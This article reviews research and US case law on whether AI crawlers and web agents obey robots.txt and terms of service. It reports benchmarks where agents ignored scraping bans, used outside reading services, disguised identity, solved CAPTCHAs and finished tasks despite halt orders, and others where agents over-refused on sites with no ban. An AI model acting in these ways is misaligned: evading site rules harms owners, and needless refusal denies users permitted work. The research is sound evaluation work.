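Large publishers can run both systems and keep them up to date, but most individual artists can't, as the same team found when it surveyed 203 people who share their art online. More than 97% wanted some way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of those who hadn't, three-quarters said after reading a short explanation that they would probably use it, and 77% doubted that AI companies would comply. One artist asked why companies that copyright doesn't stop would heed "a polite notice on a website".

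The survey probably overstates how worried artists are in general, because the team recruited through artists' own networks and most respondents had already taken steps against AI. Only 38 respondents had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt. Of those, 27 had never used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

The team also examined 1,182 artists' websites. More than three-quarters were on one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly. None of the artists with paid Wix had edited the file, and the researchers found the editing page confusing. Squarespace offered a simple switch that disallows ten AI crawlers, and 49 of the 293 artists on Squarespace had turned it on.

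The switch came with a promise that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but it only added lines to robots.txt. An artist who believed the promise would have had no reason to look for a tool that actually blocks crawlers. Bytespider read the San Diego team's robots.txt and took the pages anyway, and it could have done the same on the artist's site.

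## Controlled tests of AI agents

Server logs record which pages a program fetched, but not whether it had read the site's rules or what it would have done if the user had worded the request differently. In a laboratory, researchers choose the model, the request and the rule, and can record every step. Most tests published in 2026 used language models with simple tools for opening pages or running commands, not the commercial products built on those models.

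### Six models and 1,895 websites

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents obey websites' bans on scraping, the automated collection of a site's content. It started with the 3,000 most visited sites in a ranking based on Chrome usage. It excluded adult sites, sites mainly in languages other than English, sites closed to US visitors, and sites that allow scraping only on conditions such as non-commercial use, leaving 1,895. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service, robots.txt or both, and the other 269 did not prohibit it in either.

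In each trial, the team asked an agent to scrape one site's landing page. The agent's only tool downloaded the page at a given address, and the agent could use it up to five times, enough to check robots.txt and the terms first. If the agent fetched ordinary content from a site with a ban, the trial counted as a violation. The compliance rate is the share of the 1,626 sites from which the agent fetched no such content.

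Each of the six models received eight versions of the request. The neutral version contained only the request. Others mentioned that most sites have scraping policies, told the agent to comply, linked to the rules, or included their full text. The strongest version included the full text and warned that breaking the rules might breach a contract or violate a US computer-crime law. The last told the agent to ignore the rules.

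| Model | Neutral request | Rules linked | Rules pasted in, with legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

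When agents were told only that sites have policies, no model's compliance rate exceeded 5.7%. Telling them to comply, without supplying the rules, raised Claude's rate to 40.1% and Gemini's to 26.8%. Pasting in the text of the rules produced the largest increase. Even without a legal warning, it brought Claude to 83.6%, Gemini to 75.2% and GPT-5.2 to 73.9%, though Qwen stayed at 2.9%. GPT-5.2 complied less when the warning was added.

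Few users paste a site's terms of service into a request, so the neutral column is probably closest to ordinary use. Imperial and colleagues suggest that model providers, rather than users, might have to supply such instructions, for instance in the system prompt, which is the text a developer puts before every conversation.

### Reading the rules and obeying them

When the request linked to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt in every trial and the terms page in 82.8% of them, but complied in only 14.2%. Claude also opened robots.txt in every trial but complied in fewer than half.

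To find out why, the team sampled 1,260 violations and had another model sort the agents' stated reasons, which were present in only 535 cases. In about 70% of those, the agent said that robots.txt permitted the fetch and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as permission. In fewer than 1%, it argued that the terms weren't binding. Imperial and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly failed at legal interpretation and seldom rejected the rules outright. That fits the 535 explanations, but the agents didn't explain the other 725 violations, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior.

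The tool probably caused some of the failures. It returned only the first 8,000 characters of a page, while pasted terms could run to 100,000. An agent that opened the page might therefore miss a scraping ban in a contract's twelfth section that it could have read in the pasted text. So the jump from linked to pasted rules partly reflects how much of the rules the agents could see.

Some links also led to the wrong page. Imperial and colleagues print four sample runs, all by Claude, and the "terms" link didn't lead to the site's general terms of service in any of them. One led to a Microsoft page about recycling. Claude read Microsoft's robots.txt, found that it allowed access to the landing page, noted that the recycling page was not the terms of use, and fetched the landing page, which counted as a violation. At the car rental company Budget, whose site didn't ban scraping, the link led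 to a privacy notice. Claude looked for the real terms, couldn't read them because the page needed JavaScript, and declined to scrape as a precaution, which counted as refusing too much.

Once the rules were in the prompt, most agents stopped checking the website. In trials with the legal warning, Claude opened robots.txt 1.6% of the time. Skipping the check saves time, but a user could paste in invented terms and the agent would be unlikely to notice.

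### Refusing when nothing forbids it

An agent that refused every request would have a perfect compliance rate, so the rate means little without a count of how often the agent also refused on the 269 sites that had no ban. Imperial and colleagues call these cases over-refusals. The last column below shows the compliance rate minus the over-refusal rate, which would be about zero for an agent that always refused or refused at random.

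| Who, and under which request | Refused, sites with a ban | Refused, sites without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to comply | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 points |
| Claude, rules pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 points |
| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 points |
| Gemini, told to comply | 26.8% | 12.6% | 14.2 points |
| Gemini, rules pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 points |
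| People, neutral request | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 points |
| People, rules linked | 57.3% | 42.8% | 14.5 points |
| People, legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives Claude's over-refusal rate as 98.5% without mentioning that this figure comes only from the request to ignore the rules. Claude seems to have refused because of that instruction, without checking whether the site had any rules to ignore. A company might reasonably prefer this to the opposite error. But it means Claude's 99.7% compliance rate, the highest in the study, is not evidence that it follows a site's published rules. In an earlier conference abstract, Imperial and colleagues wrote that agents "regularly" refuse lawful scraping. The November version says "sometimes", which fits the data better.

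The human figures come from 180 Americans recruited online and split into six groups of 30. Each person decided whether to scrape 15 sites. Pressing the "Scrape" button only displayed a saved copy, so no site received any traffic. The team tested three of the eight requests, and people given the legal warning had to open the rules to read them.

The abstract's statement that people comply about as often as agents is roughly true for the legal warning but not for the neutral request, where people complied on nearly half of the sites and five of the six models almost never did. Much of people's compliance with the neutral request was general caution, since the same request led them to refuse 38.9% of the sites that had no ban. They had no button for viewing the rules in that condition, so many were presumably guessing. Refusing also had little downside for them, because a participant who pressed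 "Do not scrape" moved on to the next site and was paid the same, whereas an agent that declines has failed to do what its user asked.

People opened the rules less often than the agents did. When the study supplied links, they looked at the terms for 38.9% of the sites with a ban. Across the study, people complied 67.1% of the time when they had read the terms and 55.7% when they hadn't. The difference is modest, and people who read terms may be more cautious to begin with.

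### What the 5% figure measures

The headline result, that most agents comply less than 5% of the time, mainly concerns terms of service rather than robots.txt. Of the 1,626 sites, 1,024 prohibited scraping only in their terms of service, 101 only in robots.txt, and 501 in both. On those 1,024 sites, an agent that said robots.txt permitted the fetch was right, and a crawler that fully obeyed the Robots Exclusion Protocol would also have fetched the page.

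The team also used a broad definition of a ban in a company's terms. They counted any clause against copying or reproducing content, reasoning that scraping involves copying, and any clause that allowed bots only with permission or only for search engines. Many companies include a clause against copying without thinking about agents.

The definition of a robots.txt ban was also broad, covering both files that disallow the whole site for everyone and files that block a named AI crawler such as ClaudeBot. But the test agents called themselves AcademicResearchBot/1.0, so a file that blocked only ClaudeBot had no rule for them. An agent that fetched a page from such a site may have gone against the owner's wishes, but it did not break the file's rules.

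By this definition, 602 sites had a robots.txt ban. Imperial and colleagues do not report compliance for those sites separately in the paper or its appendices, but the overall rates set an upper bound. A model that complied on 5% of the 1,626 sites did so on about 81. Even if all 81 were among the 602, it complied with at most 13.5% of the robots.txt bans. With a neutral request, most of the models therefore did not comply with the great majority of these bans.

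When the rules were linked, the limits are too wide to be useful. Claude complied on about 675 sites, which is more than 602. It may have obeyed every robots.txt ban and overlooked nearly every ban that appeared only in the terms, or it may have obeyed few of either kind and refused for other reasons. The team has released its results and labels for each site, so others could check which explanation is right.

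Some violations seem less serious than others. Websites usually link to their terms from the landing page, so an agent that opened that page to look for the terms had already committed a violation. GPT-5.2's behavior on 409 of the 1,895 sites looks worse, because it fetched content through an outside reading service, which downloads a page and passes on the text. The site owner's log would then show the service's visit, and a rule addressed to the agent would not apply to the service. Imperial and colleagues treat this as ordinary access, and they don't claim that any run broke the law.

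### A notice that the agent can't overlook

ScrapeBench's agents usually had to look for the rules, but in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), the server displayed them when each agent logged in. The notice stated that automated and AI access was prohibited and included a request that AI agents disconnect. Each agent had a working login and a harmless job, which was to check how much disk space was free. The test used SSH, a system for logging in to a remote computer and typing commands, so it is only an analogy for websites.

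Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini each withdrew in all 20 of its runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. The overall rate was 82.5%, from which Munirathinam excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.3, because it mostly produced garbled output. Without the notice, agents finished the job in 98 of 100 runs. The notice was short, addressed AI agents directly and appeared before the agent had done any work, all of which presumably helped. Together with ScrapeBench's results for pasted rules, this suggests that many models will follow a rule they are shown, and that the weak point is getting the rule to them.

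The agents did not follow every kind of rule. A milder notice with a request to slow down, similar to "Crawl-delay" for crawlers, had no measurable effect. Munirathinam points out that an agent has no built-in way to tell how fast it is sending requests, so a speed limit probably belongs in the surrounding code. Another notice allowed the agent to continue but included a request to acknowledge the warning, which no agent did in 100 runs. This suggests that site rules may fail if they depend on the agent passing a message to its user.

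The user's instructions can also outweigh the notice. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs, but when its instructions said that the server's owner had authorized the check, it withdrew in only one. GPT-4o mini withdrew every time in both cases. Munirathinam considers GPT-4o's response arguably correct, since an owner can allow exceptions. But the agent had no way to verify the claim, and a dishonest user could make the same one.

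An agent may also encounter a rule in the middle of a task, for example in a notice at a shop's checkout. Munirathinam tested this with an order to halt, sent after the agent's first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never stopped in 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been the least obedient of the four models at login, stopped in 16 of 20 runs. Obedience at login therefore didn't predict obedience during a task.

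Munirathinam then added code that detected the halt order and ended the run. The code stopped all 120 runs across six models, while the same models without it stopped in only 28 of 120. The perfect score is unsurprising because the code ends the run regardless of what the model does.

### Blocked pages and legitimate detours

In ScrapeBench, an agent could obey a ban only by disappointing its user. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) often gave agents a legitimate alternative. The user asks for something specific, such as a figure from a journal article, and supplies a link, but there is an obstacle, such as a paywall, a login, a CAPTCHA, a rule in robots.txt or a dead link. The agent should look for a legitimate copy, such as one in a university's archive. If it finds only a different version, it should say so, and if it finds nothing, it should tell the user and explain the obstacle.

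The benchmark has 855 tasks. Of these, 675 take place in a sandbox, an artificial web with 161 hosts. They consist of 225 requests, each in three versions: with no barrier, with a barrier and a legitimate way around it, and with a barrier and no way around it. The other 180 tasks replay responses that the team recorded from 121 real hosts in October 2026, along with those hosts' robots.txt files.

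A task counts as a violation if the agent does at least one prohibited thing. Examples are fetching a path that robots.txt disallows, solving a CAPTCHA on the user's behalf, extracting text hidden behind a paywall, disguising its identity and using leaked passwords. In the main experiment, the prompt mentioned none of these prohibitions. The agent had to recognize them from the sites, as it would on the live web. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models, including these:

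| Model | Violation rate, sandbox | Violation rate, replayed real sites |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next | 12.3% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 28.7% | 42.1% |
| Average of all 13 | 11.0% | 17.7% |

On the replayed sites, GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) was far better at getting around barriers than GPT-4o mini (July 2024), completing 86.2% of the tasks compared with 49.4%, but their violation rates were identical. Among Alibaba's smaller models, Qwen3.8-27B violated the policy nearly twice as often as the older and weaker Qwen3-8B in both settings. More capable agents find more ways to reach an answer, including some that are forbidden.

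Persistence probably matters as well. When no legitimate source existed, DeepSeek's model kept trying for more than 37 steps on average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 stopped in fewer than ten. Each extra step is another chance to break a rule. The drawback of Haiku's caution is that it found a legitimate alternative in only 27.6% of the sandbox tasks that had one, compared with 52.0% for DeepSeek.

Liu and colleagues also tested a prompt that told DeepSeek's model to respect robots.txt, identify itself honestly and leave CAPTCHAs to the user, among other rules. The model's violation rate in the sandbox fell from 11.0% to 8.3%, so about three-quarters of the violations remained. The test covered only this model, and the prompt also contained a checklist for the final report, which may account for some of the change. Running the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left the rate at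 11.4%.

None of these rates measures compliance with robots.txt alone, because only 20 of the 180 replayed tasks are about automated-access rules. An agent that broke those rules in all 20 tasks and committed no other violations would have a violation rate of 11%. The average of 17.7% therefore doesn't show that agents obey robots.txt more than 80% of the time.

The gap between AgentHeal's 11% and ScrapeBench's violation rates of over 95% is not good evidence that agents have improved, because the two benchmarks have no models in common and differ in their tasks and in what they count. All 1,626 ScrapeBench sites banned what the user asked the agent to do. Many of AgentHeal's tasks involve a dead link or a broken server, where there may be no rule to break, and a third of the sandbox tasks have no barrier at all. ScrapeBench also counts bans that appear only in the terms of service, whereas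 AgentHeal counts a wider range of acts, some of which, such as using leaked passwords, are much worse than opening a landing page.

Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Max, and the models in Munirathinam's login test are even older. AgentHeal tests more current models, but its commercial models other than GPT-6.1 Sol are mostly small and cheap. ScrapeBench's exact percentages are therefore out of date. Its finding that rules in the prompt work much better than rules on the site may hold for longer, although AgentHeal's single test of a policy prompt found a much smaller effect.

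### From bare models to products

A company that sells an agent chooses the software through which the model accesses the web. One open-source tool for fetching pages, *mcp-server-fetch 2025.4.7*, obeys robots.txt by default when the model decides to open a page, but not when the user requests it directly. Whoever installs the tool can turn this check off. If ScrapeBench had used a tool like this, the model could not have fetched a page that robots.txt disallowed for it, however the user worded the request. The check would not have blocked access to the 1,024 sites that stated their bans only in their terms.

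This may be why Claude behaved so differently in a test of finished products. When Search Engine World tested twelve assistants, only Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity left the disallowed page alone. The other nine fetched it, including Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, whose request came through an outside scraping company. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never complied in ScrapeBench's neutral condition, yet the Claude app obeyed robots.txt in this test. Anthropic promises that its bots honor robots.txt, so the app's fetching software probably checks the file. But the assistants faced an explicit robots.txt rule and had no terms of service to interpret.

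A company may build a check into one product but not another. Anthropic, for example, hosts browsers that Claude uses to complete users' tasks. It calls them Claude-Agent and treats them separately from its three crawlers and fetchers. Tests of the Claude model or the chat app cannot show how those browsers behave.

Product design can also make compliance worse, because even a model that follows every rule it sees could be used in a product that hides from the sites it visits. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents, at least six of which use code and network addresses meant to imitate human browsing and get past bot detection. Munirathinam, citing the same index, reports that only six of 30 agents are documented as having crawlers that respect robots.txt.

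Websites also respond to the agents that visit them. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues visited 555 merchants' sites with software that openly identified itself as automated, they couldn't read the home page at 105 of them (19%), and the share among travel sites was 43%. A developer whose agent identifies itself and cannot read this many sites has a reason to disguise it. A laboratory test that supplies the agent's identity in advance omits this incentive.

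None of these experiments tests the rule that a person must confirm each purchase, which might be the rule an online shop cares about most. AgentHeal's sandbox includes online stores, but under its policy prompt, a request to buy something already authorizes the payment, and the agent should place the order without asking again.

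## US court decisions on ignored robots.txt files

Robots.txt is not a law, so a website owner who sues the operator of a crawler that ignored it has to rely on existing law. US owners have tried property law, copyright, contract and the federal anti-hacking statute. (In Europe, some opt-outs have legal force of their own, which was the issue in the German case Kneschke v. LAION.) Judges have seldom had to say much about the file itself. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a December 2025 search of the legal database Westlaw for "robots.txt" or "robot exclusion" produced 17 hits.

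How much a ruling settles depends on the stage of the case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that rests largely on who seems likely to win. On summary judgment, the judge decides on the evidence without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Even then, one federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another.

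### Refusal and silence

In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), robots.txt helped show that an owner had refused permission. Bidder's Edge ran a site that compared online auctions, and its crawler queried eBay about 100,000 times a day. eBay's robots.txt and user agreement both barred robots it had not approved. eBay also told Bidder's Edge to stop and blocked its network addresses, but Bidder's Edge used proxy servers to get around the blocks. A federal judge in California granted eBay a preliminary injunction on its claim of trespass to chattels, which means interference with movable property, in this case eBay's servers. One of his reasons was that eBay explicitly notified automated visitors that they were not allowed.

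It is unclear how much the robots.txt file mattered, because eBay had made its refusal clear in many other ways. A site with only a "Disallow" line would have a weaker case, and it would also have to show harm. Bidder's Edge accounted for at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but the judge worried about what would happen if other crawlers joined in. Three years later, in Intel v. Hamidi, the California Supreme Court held that trespass to chattels requires damage to a computer system or impairment of how it works. A web agent that makes a dozen requests to a shop does not damage or impair the shop's system.

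Operators have also cited robots.txt as evidence that an owner agreed to copying. In Field v. Google (2006), Blake Field, a lawyer, sued Google for offering cached copies of 51 of his works that he had posted on his website. His robots.txt allowed all robots. He also left out a "no-archive" tag, a related convention that goes in a page's code, though he knew it would have kept his pages out of the cache. A federal judge in Nevada granted Google summary judgment on several grounds, including an implied license, which is permission that a court infers from someone's conduct.

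Associated Press v. Meltwater (2013) shows that the absence of a robots.txt rule ordinarily does little to help a crawler's operator defend against a copyright claim. Meltwater crawled news sites, including those of publishers that license AP stories, and sent excerpts to paying subscribers. It argued that AP had implicitly consented by not requiring those publishers to block crawlers with robots.txt. A federal judge in New York ruled for AP on infringement. She found no meeting of minds in the absence of a rule, and objected that Meltwater's theory would make copyright owners responsible for preventing copying, when the copier needs permission.

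The two decisions are compatible. Field knew what Google would do and how to stop it, and he wanted it to happen so that he could sue. Most owners are in a different position. Most of the artists in the San Diego team's survey had never heard of robots.txt, so it would be strange to treat their failure to opt out as a choice. An AI company that treated a missing opt-out as a license to train would therefore be taking a risk.

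### Section 1201 and the case where the file worked

Owners would gain much more if robots.txt counted as a digital lock. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), makes it illegal to break such a lock. A plaintiff must prove that a technological measure "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work and that the defendant circumvented it.

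Under the statute, a measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a visitor to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get to the work. To circumvent a measure is to descramble or decrypt a work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the owner's authority.

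Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act, so the total can be very large when a program makes millions of requests. The defendant in one of the cases below calculated that the minimum would be $7.06 trillion, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

In Healthcare Advocates v. Harding (2007), a federal judge in Pennsylvania treated robots.txt as a technological measure. Staff at the defendant law firm had used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to view old versions of an opponent's website. The opponent had already added a robots.txt file to keep the Archive's visitors from seeing those copies. Under the Archive's policy at the time, requests for them should have returned nothing.

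The robots.txt file therefore did control access, but only because the Archive's software enforced it. The judge stressed that robots.txt does not always count as an access control. The law firm still won, because its staff had only requested the pages, which the Archive's malfunctioning servers then delivered, and requesting them was not circumvention.

### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis publishes more than 45 media brands, including Mashable, CNET and IGN, mostly without paywalls. It sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, claiming, among other things, that OpenAI violated section 1201 when GPTBot scraped its sites despite "Disallow" lines in their robots.txt files. Judge Stein dismissed that claim on December 15, 2025 (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). On his blog, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman calls the decision the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

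Stein found that the claim failed both parts of the test. He wrote that robots.txt does not effectively control access to a page any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, since a crawler needs no information, process or treatment to fetch a disallowed page. The claim failed the second part because circumvention requires an act that disables the measure, comparable to decrypting a file or breaking into a computer, and Ziff Davis had alleged only that OpenAI disregarded an instruction. Stein distinguished Healthcare Advocates because robots.txt in that case would have stopped a Wayback Machine user from seeing the page.

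Ziff Davis asked to amend its complaint to add allegations about industry practice. It alleged that reputable companies configure their crawlers to read and obey robots.txt automatically, and that a crawler configured this way cannot scrape a site that disallows it. OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use the file to block GPTBot. According to the proposed complaint, OpenAI's employees then found that obeying the file hindered their work, and the company reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it.

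Three days after the first ruling, Stein denied the amendment as futile. He took all of these allegations as true and concluded that they made the problem clearer, because on Ziff Davis's own account, robots.txt stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker has chosen to make it read and obey the file. Proof that every reputable operator makes that choice shows how operators behave, but the test under section 1201 is how the measure itself works.

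In legal terms, a "Disallow" line is a request rather than an access control. A login form is an access control because it keeps out even programs written without it in mind.

Ziff Davis's second attempt was stronger than the word "futile" suggests. The statute's verbs include "deactivate," and the publisher had described OpenAI switching off a working check for robots.txt. Stein did not need to decide whether that was circumvention, because he had already found that there was no access control to circumvent. But the check was part of OpenAI's own software, so under this theory a company that obeyed robots.txt for a year and then stopped would be liable, while one that had never read the file would not. That would discourage companies from adding the check.

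The same reasoning presumably makes agent-permissions.json a request too, since the agent's operator decides whether to install a driver that enforces it.

Stein did not decide whether OpenAI could lawfully copy the articles, because OpenAI had not asked him to dismiss the main copyright claims, which concern training and ChatGPT's output. The case was still going in June 2026, when OpenAI challenged a different claim, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Ziff Davis could still appeal the section 1201 ruling once the case ends.

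### A bot detector as an access control

Two lawsuits from 2025 tested section 1201 on a measure that does stop programs. SerpApi, a Texas company, sells Google's search results to customers including Perplexity. In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, which sends a piece of code called a "challenge" to visitors it doesn't recognize. An ordinary browser runs the code and returns the right answers without the user noticing, but most automated systems can't, so they are refused. Google alleged that SerpApi got around this by making its queries look as if they came from people, and by solving a challenge once and sharing the resulting pass with other browsers.

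In Google v. SerpApi, Judge Gonzalez Rogers, in California, dismissed Google's claims on July 20, 2026. She accepted that Google had adequately alleged circumvention of its SearchGuard system, as PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains. But section 1201 covers only measures that protect copyrighted works, and many results pages contain no copyrighted content that Google could identify, so she permanently dismissed the claims about those pages. Other pages include licensed pictures in an information box, but Google had pleaded no facts to show that the pictures' owners had authorized SearchGuard. She allowed Google to amend its claims about those pages.

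Eleven days later, Judge Engelmayer in New York let most of Reddit v. SerpApi go ahead. Reddit had sued SerpApi and Perplexity for taking excerpts of Reddit posts from Google's results. SerpApi's main objection, taken from an older case about printer cartridges, was that a lock on the back door does not control access to a house whose front door has no lock. Anyone with a browser could read the same excerpts, so SerpApi argued that SearchGuard did not control access to them. PPC Land's *SerpApi pushes to kill Reddit's DMCA suit over Google scraping* sets out this argument.

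Engelmayer rejected it. According to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition system that opens the door only for residents. Unlike Google's complaint, Reddit's described agreements that restrict how partners may use its data and require them to protect the data from unauthorized access. Engelmayer held that such broad authority was enough without specifically mentioning SearchGuard.

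| Question under section 1201 | robots.txt (Ziff Davis) | SearchGuard (Google's suit, July) | SearchGuard (Reddit's suit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stop a program that ignores it? | No | Yes, as alleged | Yes, as alleged |
| Is there a copyrighted work behind it? | Yes | Only on some pages | Plausibly |
| Did the copyright owner authorize it? | Yes, it was the publisher's own file | Not shown | Plausibly |
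| Did the defendant circumvent it? | No | Plausibly | Plausibly |
| Result | Claim dismissed | Claims dismissed, part permanently | Main claims continue |

Google amended its complaint in August and named four sources of authority: its license from Reddit, agreements with two unnamed partners, and its own privacy policy. In a brief again asking the judge to dismiss the case, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had not shown the court any of the three contracts and had only quoted Reddit's description of its contract from the New York lawsuit. On November 9, Gonzalez Rogers found all four sources inadequate. She gave Google until November 30 to amend once more, or she would dismiss the case for good. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that she did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful.

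The New York court therefore found Reddit's arrangement with Google sufficient, while the California court did not. The complaints differed, and Reddit is in a better position than Google to say what Reddit authorized. Still, a higher court may eventually have to decide how specific an owner's permission must be.

A newspaper that puts a bot check in front of its own articles should not face either of Google's difficulties, since it owns the articles and chose the check. If the newspaper could prove that an AI company sent disguised requests after a firewall blocked its declared crawler, as Cloudflare alleged Perplexity did, its section 1201 claim would be much stronger than Ziff Davis's. Hiring another company to do the scraping might not protect an AI company from such a claim. Engelmayer held that Reddit had plausibly alleged circumvention by Perplexity itself, because Perplexity allegedly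 configured and ran the searches with SerpApi's tool.

However, Section 1201 has limits that matter for the newer conventions. Engelmayer dismissed a further claim under the part of the section that protects measures against copying, because SearchGuard controls access to content and not its later use. Adding a bot check to a stated preference against AI training therefore doesn't create a digital lock on training. The section also doesn't help a shop that objects to an agent buying something without asking its user, because that complaint doesn't concern access to a copyrighted work.

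### Terms and promises

A website can enforce its terms under contract law without a technical barrier, but only if the visitor agreed to them. Register.com v. Verio (2004) is the leading case on whether a program's visits can create such an agreement. Register.com, a domain name registrar, let the public look up the owners of new domains. Verio used automated queries every day to collect the owners' contact details and sell them services. Register.com's terms forbade this kind of marketing but appeared only with the results of each query. Verio argued that it had never agreed to the terms because it saw them after receiving the data.

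The appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against Verio, which had argued that it wasn't bound by the terms because it saw them only after receiving the data. That argument might have worked for a first visit, but Verio came back daily, knew the terms and kept taking the data. The court compared it to someone who picks up an apple at a roadside stand, sees the price only on the way out, and returns every day for another without paying.

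This could matter for robots.txt because a server log shows who has fetched the file. ByteDance, whose crawler read the San Diego researchers' file before ignoring it, would find it hard to claim ignorance. The 20 ChatGPT apps that never requested the file might have a better excuse, which is perverse because the convention depends on programs reading it. However, a "Disallow" line offers no terms to accept, so it looks less like a contract than Register.com's notice did. A robots.txt file that links to a license, as Really Simple Licensing provides, is closer to a contract.

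Even clear terms may not cover a crawler. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), a federal judge in California gave summary judgment to Bright Data, which sells scraped data. He found that Meta's terms governed people's use of Facebook and Instagram and did not prohibit scraping public pages without logging in. The decision interpreted one company's contract, which that company can rewrite. SerpApi makes it sound like a general rule by citing it as a finding that scraping public data was not "unauthorized".

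Federal copyright law also preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim on this ground, and Engelmayer dismissed two of Reddit's state-law claims for the same reason. A state-law claim needs an extra element, such as a broken promise, to avoid preemption.

In *Reddit v. Anthropic*, Reddit sued in a California state court in June 2025 over the scraping of its users' posts to train Claude, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court. On March 30, 2026, a federal judge sent it back to state court, concluding that the claims were not really about copyright but about contractual limits on access, interference with servers, privacy obligations to users and misrepresentation, as Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) reports.

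Here robots.txt is evidence of a broken promise. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), Reddit alleges that Anthropic publicly claimed to honor robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit's site, and it offers this in support of a claim for fraudulent business practices. The allegation is unproven. If the theory succeeds, an operator's published policy would be worth more to an owner than the file. It would also penalize only companies that make promises, and they can withdraw them, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT-User. (Nothing suggests that a lawsuit was the reason.)

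The March ruling decided which court should hear the case, but not whether Reddit should win. Anthropic has raised preemption again in the state court, where the two sides argued for nearly two hours on August 12 (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, thought the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument, but the judge did not indicate how he would rule.

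### The law against hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it illegal to access a computer "without authorization" or to go beyond the access one has been given. If a "Disallow" line in robots.txt could withdraw authorization, ignoring it might be a crime.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up a license plate in a police database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. Under the Court's test, liability depends on whether the "gates" to that part of the computer are open to the user, regardless of motive. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technology can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. If a contract or policy can, a robots.txt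 file might also count as a gate.

hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) makes that unlikely for public pages. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn's robots.txt barred bots other than those it had approved, such as Google's, and LinkedIn had also sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop. The federal appeals court for the western states nevertheless upheld a preliminary injunction in hiQ's favor. It thought the act probably does not cover pages that anyone can open without a login, because such a site has no gates to raise or lower.

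hiQ still lost in the end. The trial judge later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a judgment for LinkedIn by consent. The same scraping that probably wasn't hacking was a breach of contract, so "scraping public data is legal", a common summary of hiQ, is wrong.

Pages behind a login are different because the login restricts access. Web agents differ most from crawlers here, since an agent may log in with its user's own password. Amazon v. Perplexity concerns this kind of access. In a brief in that case, EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argues that developers should not be liable for where their users go.

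### How final the answers are

Among the decisions in which robots.txt played some part, only three rest on a full look at the evidence about it:

| Case | Role of robots.txt | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000) | One of several signs of refusal | Preliminary injunction |
| Field v. Google (2006) | An open file, with a missing tag, supported consent | Summary judgment |
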